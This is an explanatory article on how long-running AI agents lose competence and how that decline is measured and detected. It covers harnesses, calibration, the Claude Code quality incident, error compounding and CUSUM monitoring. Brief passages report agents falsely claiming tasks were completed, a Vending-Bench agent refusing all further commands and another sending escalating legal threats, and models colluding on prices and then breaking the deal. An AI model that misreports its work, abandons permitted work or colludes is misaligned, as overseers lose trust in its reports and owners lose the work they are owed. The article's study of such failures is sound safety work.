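# AI agents that detect their own loss of capability and reorganize their plans

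## What it means for an AI agent to monitor its own competence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Some agents work for days or months, and they can get worse at their job during that time because someone updates their software, their notes go out of date, or a tool they rely on stops working properly. Competence monitoring means measuring how well an agent still performs, so that the agent or the people responsible for it can drop a task, hand it to someone else or repair the agent. The idea is older than language models. Software engineers have worked on self-managing computer systems since the early 2000s, and roboticists have built machines that compare their movements with a model of their own body. A newer development is that the language model doing the work often also evaluates how well the work is going.

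### An agent and its parts

Suppose a company has an agent maintain the software for its online shop for a year. The agent reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and submits each change to the company's engineers. The agent is built around a model, in this case a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The continuation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay the same while the agent works.

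A model cannot open a file by itself; it needs a harness, the software around it that turns it into an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this type as an LLM plus a harness. The harness consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control loop. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), its functions include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when work may stop. In the control loop, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

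That text is the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next step. The context has a limited length, and during normal use it is the only thing that carries information from one model call to the next. Information that has to last for months therefore goes into memory, meaning files or a database from which the harness copies selected passages back into the context. In the shop, memory might hold a note from March to run the tests in the folder "checkout" before submitting a payment change. This is good advice until May, when an engineer moves the payment tests to another folder. The tests left in the old folder still pass, but none of them covers payments, and nobody corrects the note.

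### What counts as degradation

Degradation is a fall in an agent's chance of success on tasks of unchanged difficulty. If *p<sub>t</sub>(x)* is the chance that the agent, as it stands at time *t*, succeeds at task *x* under a fixed standard of success, then the agent has degraded between March and June when the average of *p<sub>t</sub>(x)* over the same set of tasks is lower in June. The stale note degrades the agent even though its weights have not changed. In March, the tests exposed the agent's mistakes in payment code, and it corrected them before submitting. In June, it runs the wrong tests, sees them pass and submits the mistakes.

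A record of results can show a similar drop when the agent is as good as ever. The tasks may have become harder, for example if the company has moved from fixing single bugs to rewriting the whole payment system. The goal may have changed, for example if the company now rejects undocumented changes that it would have accepted in March. Or the agent may have had bad luck. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will succeed at six or fewer tasks in about one of every eight batches of ten.

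The distinction between a degraded agent and a harder task is awkward in long-running work, where an agent can make its own tasks harder. An agent that patches code carelessly for months makes the code harder to change, but by the definition its tasks have become harder and the agent has not degraded. A broken tool does count as degradation, because the tools are part of the harness and the harness is part of the agent. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ, and repairing the agent will not fix the code it has already written.

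### From a measurement to a change

Responding to degradation takes four steps, and each one works on what the previous one produced.

| Part of the loop | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Task results, tool errors, the agent's own estimates | An estimate of current performance, with its uncertainty |
| Diagnose | That estimate, logs, a history of changes to the agent and its surroundings | A likely cause, or several candidates |
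| Decide | The likely cause, the open tasks, the costs of failure and delay | A chosen response |
| Reconfigure | The chosen response and permission to carry it out | A changed plan or a changed agent, whose results feed the next measurement |

In the shop, the measurement might be that engineers sent back three in ten payment changes in June, up from one in ten in March, while the rate for other changes stayed the same. The diagnosis starts from the fact that only payment changes got worse, and only since May, when the log records that a folder moved. A sensible decision is to keep fixing ordinary bugs and give payment work to an engineer until the right tests run again. Someone, or the agent itself, then reassigns the tasks and corrects the note. The diagnosis matters because a faulty model update could also have produced these figures, and correcting the note wouldn't fix that.

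This loop adapts one that Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, proposed at IBM for data centers too complex for human administrators. Their "autonomic manager" monitors a piece of hardware or software, analyzes what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) identifies the same structure in a coding agent's ordinary cycle of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. But the autonomic manager monitors the component itself, while a coding agent that reads a failed test and fixes the code is only checking its work. Detecting that the agent fails more often than it did in March requires comparing results across many tasks.

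The idea also comes from psychology, where monitoring and regulating one's own thinking is called metacognition. A student who notices that they haven't understood a page and rereads it is doing both. Monitoring can also happen without regulation. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that language models may carry signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions, in which case the measurement in the loop does not affect the decision.

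### Changing the plan and changing the agent

A plan change means continuing, reordering, dropping or handing over tasks without changing the agent itself. In a handover, the agent transfers a task to another agent or a person who accepts it. In self-modification, the agent makes a lasting change to its own instructions, memory, tools, harness or weights. Self-reconfiguration covers both plan changes and self-modification.

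A practical way to tell a change of plan from self-modification is to imagine starting the agent afresh on a new task. If it would act exactly as before, only the plan has changed. Giving the payment work to an engineer is therefore a change of plan. Correcting the note is self-modification, since every later payment task will start from different text. If the agent wrote the original note in March, that was also self-modification, though small and useful at the time. An agent that can write to its own memory routinely modifies itself, without anyone having decided that it should.

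Some designers separate plan changes from self-modification. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an agent for operating apps with a fast loop that handles the current task and a slow loop that, after the task ends, reviews the whole record and rewrites long-term memory. This separation makes sense because a bad plan change spoils the tasks it touches, while a bad self-modification also spoils later tasks and may damage the agent's ability to notice the error. One safeguard is a gate, a check outside the agent that determines whether a proposed change takes lasting effect.

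### Confidence and success in numbers

Self-assessment is an agent's own estimate of its condition or its chance of success. Suppose the shop's agent states a probability of success before each of ten tasks, and the engineers then record whether it succeeded. The figures are invented. For each success, the last column gives the number of failed tasks that the agent had rated less likely to succeed.

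| Task | Stated probability | Outcome | Failures with lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a menu | 0.98 | Success | 5 |
| Update the opening hours | 0.95 | Success | 5 |
| Add a field to the address form | 0.92 | Success | 5 |
| Fix a rounding error in refunds | 0.90 | Failure | |
| Speed up the product search | 0.85 | Success | 4 |
| Accept a new type of card | 0.80 | Failure | |
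| Repair image uploads | 0.75 | Success | 3 |
| Take payments in a second currency | 0.70 | Failure | |
| Merge two customer databases | 0.60 | Failure | |
| Move the site to a new framework | 0.55 | Failure | |

Overconfidence is the average predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate. The ten probabilities add up to 8.00, so the average prediction is 0.80. The agent succeeded at five of the ten tasks, a rate of 0.50, so its overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

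AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. With five successes and five failures, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The last column counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 22, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

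So this agent ranks its tasks well but is badly overconfident. Subtracting 0.30 from every stated probability would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.88, because the order of the tasks would stay the same. An agent that answers 0.50 every time would show no overconfidence on these ten tasks, but its AUROC would be 0.5 (ties count as half) because its answers contain no information about which tasks will fail. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) use "bias" for overconfidence or underconfidence and "sensitivity" for how well confidence separates successes from failures, and they warn that researchers often conflate the two.

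If the agent in the table hands over every task it gives less than an even chance of success, it hands over none and fails five. If 0.30 is first subtracted from each estimate, it hands over four tasks, three of which it would have failed. But if an engineer has time for only one task, the uncorrected ranking is good enough to pick it.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen at every level of confidence. For example, it should succeed at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. This is a stricter requirement than not being overconfident. An agent that gives half its tasks a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%, and then succeeds at half of each group, has zero overconfidence on average but is very poorly calibrated.

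An agent's calibration can become poor when its ability declines, even if its estimates stay the same. If the agent succeeded at 80% of such tasks in March, an average prediction of 0.80 was correct. If it succeeds at only 50% in June, the same predictions are 0.30 too high on average. Fleming and Lau note that AUROC also varies with task performance, so the same person appears to have more insight on an easy task than on a hard one. A fall in an agent's AUROC may therefore mean that the agent has become worse at the task rather than worse at judging its work.

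### Inside or outside the agent

A monitor is anything that measures the agent's performance or condition, from inside the agent or outside it. The ten probabilities came from an internal monitor. The engineers' tally of returned changes is an external monitor, and so is a second program that watches the first. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes a small supervising agent with fixed rules. If the main agent takes unusually long or repeats the same call with the same parameters, say three times, the supervisor stops it and hands the task to a person with a summary of what went wrong.

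The argument for having an agent monitor itself is that it is closest to the evidence. Its context contains the commands that failed and the guesses it made where documentation was missing, while a count of returned changes arrives days later and includes none of this. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper on self-improving agents, argues that fixed control loops designed by people work less well once tasks shift or the agent's abilities outgrow them, and that agents should assess and regulate their own learning. It supports this with case studies of three systems and calls for systematic tests. It also warns that self-improvement without outside guidance could drift away from human values, and favors dividing the work between people and agents. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) similarly calls for systems that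 monitor and evaluate their own activity, correct it as it happens and apply what they learn to later behavior.

However, the fault may lie in the agent itself. If someone asks the shop's agent in June whether its payment work is going well, it follows the note, runs the tests in the old folder, sees them pass and answers yes. The same fault has spoiled both its work and its report. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise, and conclude that designers have to build in checks against the actual state of the world.

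Software engineers had their own reasons for keeping the monitor separate from the system it monitors. Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) argued in *Rainbow* that an external control mechanism is easier to analyze, modify and reuse than one woven into the system's code. Kephart and Chess wanted both arrangements, with components that monitor themselves and "sentinel" components that watch others. They also expected the boundary between manager and managed to fade in time, and perhaps to "melt away". That boundary has largely disappeared in agents that keep their own notes and grade their own work.

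A monitor outside the agent is not necessarily independent of it. A supervisor that runs on the same model may share the agent's blind spots, and one that reads the same memory will rely on the same note. The engineers' tally depends on neither the model nor the memory, but a month without returned changes can mean either that the agent did good work or that the engineers were too busy to check. It is therefore still an open question how much weight an agent's own estimate deserves at each step of the loop, and what outside evidence should support it before the agent gives up a task or changes itself.

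## How long-running agents lose competence

An agent can judge its own condition only from evidence that reaches its context, and some causes of decline leave less evidence there than others. A tool that stops working usually returns an error message. A change to the harness may leave no trace, or may delete the text that would have shown the agent what it had lost. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes, and early mistakes stay in the context, where they can cause later ones.

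### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, the AI company Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's April report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the decline to three separate changes to the product. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have this problem.

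| Change | Start | Purpose | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 | Shorter waits | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | Faster return to old sessions | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | Shorter output | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

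The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium, and after more complaints the company reversed the change to the default. The agent would have had difficulty noticing its own decline, because a session run at medium effort contains no high-effort reasoning for comparison.

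The second change went wrong because of a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of the session's text, which makes the next call cheaper. If a session sits idle for over an hour, the cache expires and the model must process all the text again, so Anthropic decided to shorten the text at that point by deleting old reasoning. The harness should have done this once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current work disappeared.

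The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. An agent in this position might notice an edit with no recorded reason, but it has no copy of the missing text to check against. The repeated deletions also produced a clearer sign outside the agent by making the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

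The third change was a standing instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agent read the instruction at every step but could not tell from reading it that it would make the code worse.

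Anthropic also had trouble detecting the decline. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent loss of quality. At first, the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults. The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

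Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending reports through the program's feedback command or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. It later asked two of its models to review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. So a model can sometimes diagnose a fault in its own harness, but only if someone shows it the harness's code, which a working agent does not normally see. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the instructions more broadly, release risky changes more slowly, and have more employees use the same version as customers.

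### Tools that change without an error

There seem to be few measurements of how much tool changes impair long-running agents, so the following example is invented. Suppose the online shop's agent uses a search tool to find every place in the code that calculates sales tax. In March the tool returns all matches, but by June an update has limited it to the first 50. The agent corrects those 50 and reports that it has finished, although the code contains 62.

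After the update, the search tool returns a shortened list, which looks to the agent like a complete one. If the update had removed the tool, the agent would have seen an error and could have looked for another way to search. The agent could detect the missing results by running a search whose number of matches it already knows, but it would need a reason to try. A log of tool versions or an engineer's complaint about the wrong tax would give it one.

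Changes to the harness can matter as much as changes to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

### Success over many steps

An agent will fail more often on longer tasks even if it doesn't degrade, meaning that it is as likely to get the hundredth step right as the first. Suppose a task takes *H* steps, each step succeeds with probability *r* regardless of what came before, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *r<sup>H</sup>*. With *r* = 0.99, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

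*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which an agent's chance of success drops to a given level *s* as ln *s* / ln *r*, where *r* is its chance of completing each step correctly. An agent with *r* = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with *r* = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693. Losing less than one percentage point of accuracy per step therefore cuts that number by a factor of ten. This means a small fault in the harness can be hard to detect in tests of short tasks and still cause long ones to fail.

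The evaluation organization METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to METR's results gives the model an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty and that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

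An owner who wants to leave an agent unattended will usually need better odds than 50%. One way to estimate an agent's odds is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of the task. This is the *r<sup>H</sup>* model with minutes of human work in place of steps, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that it fitted METR's earlier data well. Under this assumption, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours has a 0.5<sup>*t*/27</sup> chance of success on a task of *t* hours. That chance is 90% for a task of 27 × ln 0.9 / ln 0.5 ≈ 4.1 hours and 99% for a task of about 23 minutes.

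These figures are not METR's results but follow from an assumption that Ord has since given up. In February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>*k*</sup>) and *λ* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6. For a 27-hour horizon, that value gives much shorter tasks at high reliability than a constant hazard does.

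| Chance of success | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The bottom row deserves little trust in either column. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Human time is also a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Even measured 50% horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)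 calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A falling hazard can come from differences between tasks rather than from agents getting better as they work. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If some tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, the average hazard falls with task length even if the hazard within each task is constant, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. The shop agent's year of bug fixes is work of that kind, so a time horizon does not predict whether the agent will be worse in December than it was in January. Researchers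 have to track the accuracy of single steps to find that out.

### Errors that lead to more errors

As an agent takes more steps, its context gets longer and accumulates the agent's earlier mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake could not lower all the later scores.

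Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell, which counts as degradation because adding a number is the same task at turn 100 as at turn 1.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost unaffected by a long, correct history, but they also lost accuracy when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations,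 because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Having models check their own work did not reliably prevent this kind of decline, even though all of the evidence for it is in the agent's context. The researchers told models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models that reason before answering barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

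With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. This may be because their training rewards solving the task, or because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so that they approached each sum afresh. Self-conditioning in this simple form may therefore matter less for newer agents that reason before they act. But when Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of agents failing at more realistic tasks, they judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion which steps in such tasks are wrong.

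A later experiment shows that a single error can persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records and number each one. It made no counting errors across 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval also put the correct count in front of every later message, all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

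### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Outside the laboratory, the false entry in an agent's context may be a belief about the state of its work. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, language models ran a simulated vending machine business. According to the researchers, quoted in The Decoder, every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and models rarely recovered. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly extreme legal threats. Another agent refused all further commands, claiming that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to the police.

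The agents had the tools to keep trading, but they misjudged their own situation. An agent that believes its business has closed will see no reason to check the stock. The same error would also make its self-assessment unreliable, as with the shop agent's outdated note.

The current version of the test is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent must run the business for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and its score is the average of five runs. Newer models have had different problems with it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in August in which three models ran competing machines. They agreed on prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though an average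 can hide one run that went badly wrong.

### One repair with opposite results

If an agent's old mistakes cause new ones, deleting the old text might help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by keeping only a model's most recent turns in its context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when models worked from a shortened history instead of the full one. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, and the shortened history carried forward the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one.

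Mittal's study is more useful for the shape of the decline than for its size. The models are small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the projections for well-known benchmarks do not follow from the stated figures. Mittal gives an average *r* of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%. The *r<sup>H</sup>* curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was only an approximation, since accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Some declines were more abrupt. In a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen, compared with the 76% that a constant *r* would give for sixteen.

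The results on shortening probably conflict because the studies deleted different kinds of text. In the running-total task, the latest total is all a model needs from its past answers, so the deleted turns contained nothing useful and often contained errors. Mittal thinks that shortening the histories in the other study removed the agents' own earlier reasoning, as the Claude Code bug also did. The two studies used different models and shortened the text in different ways, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

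Adding text can also make performance worse. When Serval listed the codes that the model had already seen, the model made fewer mistakes in recognizing duplicates but lost count in all 20 runs. Repeating the rules before every step was even worse, and every run had a duplicate error within 25 steps. The reminder that worked was short and correct, and came from a program that had the true count.

Suppose the shop's agent starts making mistakes late in a long session. Its context may be full of failed attempts, in which case a fresh start with a short list of verified facts should help. Or it may have forgotten an early decision, for example that refunds must go through the old payment provider until July. A fresh start would then make matters worse, and a careless summary could drop safety rules along with the refund decision. The agent sees errors increase in both cases, so to find the cause,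 someone has to run the same tasks with the long and the short context and evaluate the results with a check that does not depend on either context.

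## Detecting a decline from a record of results

Before looking for the cause of a decline, people need evidence that one has happened. The shop's engineers used to send back one in ten of the agent's payment changes. If they review ten changes a month, an agent that hasn't declined will still have three or more sent back in about 7% of months. An owner who investigates every such month will have at least one false alarm in more than half of years. Waiting for a hundred results would prevent most of these false alarms, but a degraded agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

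### Adding up the evidence

Factories had the same problem with faulty products, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each result raises or lowers a running total, depending on whether it is more typical of a degraded process or a healthy one. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the rule as

*W<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + ln(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*)))

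Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the result of task *t*, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of that result if the agent is healthy, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is its probability if the agent has degraded. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold *h*.

Suppose the agent normally succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the owner wants to know if this falls to 70%. A success is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times as likely from a degraded agent as from a healthy one. The logarithm of that ratio is −0.25, so each success lowers the total by 0.25. A failure is 0.3/0.1 = 3 times as likely, so each failure raises the total by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With *h* = 5, this run of results would cause an alarm at the tenth task:

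| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Total | 0 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 4.74 | 5.84 |

Task 1 leaves the total at zero because the rule resets any negative total to zero. Without this reset, an agent could fail many times after hundreds of successes before the total rose back to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, showed the difference by simulating surgeons whose patients died 10% of the time, except for six deaths in a row just before the hundredth operation. At that operation, CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a popular chart without a reset was over its limit in only 32%.

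CUSUM also gives a rough date for the decline, since the total usually starts to climb when the agent gets worse. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) mark the period from the last zero to the alarm on each surgeon's chart, so that the surgeon can look for what changed. The shop's engineers could compare the same period on the agent's chart with the log of changes to the agent and its surroundings.

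### Delay against false alarms

After the success rate falls to 70%, the total rises by an average of 0.7 × (−0.251) + 0.3 × 1.099 ≈ 0.154 per task. It therefore takes about 5/0.154 ≈ 33 tasks to reach the alarm threshold of *h* = 5.

While the agent is healthy, the ratio *f*<sub>1</sub>/*f*<sub>0</sub> averages 1, because 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1. A total of 5 means that the ratios since the last reset multiply to *e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148. Wang and Xie show that a healthy agent's total has at most a 1 in 148 chance of reaching 5 before it returns to zero, so the average time to a false alarm is more than 148 tasks. The general form of this guarantee comes from Gary Lorden's 1971 work.

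The 148 tasks are only a minimum. A closer calculation for this example gives a delay of about 30 tasks and roughly 2,000 tasks between false alarms. The actual figure can exceed the minimum by a much larger factor when failures are rare. For a surgeon with a 5% death rate, Steiner and Woodall's limit of 2.9 guarantees an average of at least 18 patients between false alarms, but the actual average is about 1,300.

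| Threshold *h* | Average delay (*h*/0.154) | Minimum average time to a false alarm (*e<sup>h</sup>*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 tasks | 20 tasks |
| 5 | 33 tasks | 148 tasks |
| 7 | 46 tasks | 1,097 tasks |

Raising the threshold by one adds six or seven tasks to the delay and multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by 2.7. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected a small change 60 observations after it happened. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have sped up detection but caused a false alarm 388 observations before the change.

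At one task a day, 33 tasks take about a month. If the owner gives the agent 20 short test tasks a day, the average delay falls below two days. False alarms also become more frequent, coming about every hundred days instead of every five or six years, but the owner can make them rarer by raising the threshold. With *h* = 7, the delay is still under two and a half days.

These figures assume that the results are independent. Twenty tests in one session are not independent, because an early mistake in the context can cause later ones, so each test should start in a fresh session. The figures also assume that the owner has guessed the size of the decline correctly. If that guess is right, no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM with a slight adjustment to its formula. But if success falls only to 85%, the total still tends to drop back to zero, and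 an alarm takes more than 200 tasks on average.

### Harder work, remembered tests and missing outcomes

A run of failures can also mean that the work has become harder. Hospitals have the same problem. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* points out that a standard CUSUM chart may react to a change in the mix of patients rather than to worse surgery. The simplest remedy for an agent is a fixed set of test tasks, which keeps the difficulty constant.

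A monitor that has to rely on real work can adjust each score for the task's difficulty, using a formula that Steiner and Woodall describe. If a healthy agent would fail at a task with probability *p*, and degradation multiplies the odds of failure by *R*, then a failure adds ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) and a success adds ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)), which is negative. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 70% corresponds to *R* = 27/7, about 3.9.

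| Chance that a healthy agent fails | A failure adds | A success subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of a decline than failing at a hard one, but the owner needs a way to estimate *p*. Cordier and colleagues estimated the risk of each operation from the patient's age, illnesses and type of surgery, using records from a different period. The agent's own stated confidence would be easier to obtain, but it may change when the agent degrades. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* reports that the mix of patients can significantly affect how often even a risk-adjusted chart raises false alarms, so the threshold may also need adjusting.

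An agent with a memory may store the answers to a fixed test, and its score then stays high even if its other work gets worse. A model can also learn answers during training. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, reflect leaked training data or weak checks rather than real repairs.

The owner can avoid this problem by using fresh variants, such as the same rounding error in a different currency and file. The owner can run them on a copy of the agent and delete the copy afterwards. The copy needs the agent's current memory because outdated notes are one of the faults to look for. Variants may differ in difficulty, so it helps to give them to a stored copy of the March agent as well. If both do worse, the new variants are probably harder. This comparison works only while the March model is still available.

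Even good tests can miss a fault that appears only in particular conditions, such as Claude Code's caching bug, so the owner also needs results from real work. These may arrive late. If engineers take two weeks to review a change, any alarm based on their reviews is delayed by two weeks. Failures can also be recorded sooner than successes. A customer may report a failed refund the same day, while the company counts a task as successful only after a month without complaints. The latest results will then be mostly failures, unless the owner waits a month before counting any result.

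The owner never learns some outcomes and has to use a proxy, such as a second model's verdict on the work. If this model flags 60% of failed tasks and 5% of successful ones, it will flag 10.5% of a healthy agent's tasks and 21.5% of a degraded agent's. Each verdict provides about a third as much evidence as a true result, so the average delay at *h* = 5 rises from 33 tasks to about 98. The tests in the shop's old folder would be useless as a proxy for payment work.

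### Checking after every result

CUSUM requires the owner to state the success rates before and after a decline. An ordinary statistical test can use a sample of past results instead, but it limits false alarms only if the owner decides in advance when to run it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulations to test an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as results came in, the share of simulations with at least one error soon passed 10%.

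Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead, a series of bounds that are all likely to hold at once, however often someone looks. Their monitor works as follows:

1. From past tasks with known outcomes, it calculates an upper bound *U* on the agent's original error rate.
2. After each new outcome, it updates a lower bound *L<sub>t</sub>* on the current error rate.
3. It raises an alarm if *L<sub>t</sub>* > *U* + *ε*, where *ε* is the increase that the owner is willing to tolerate.

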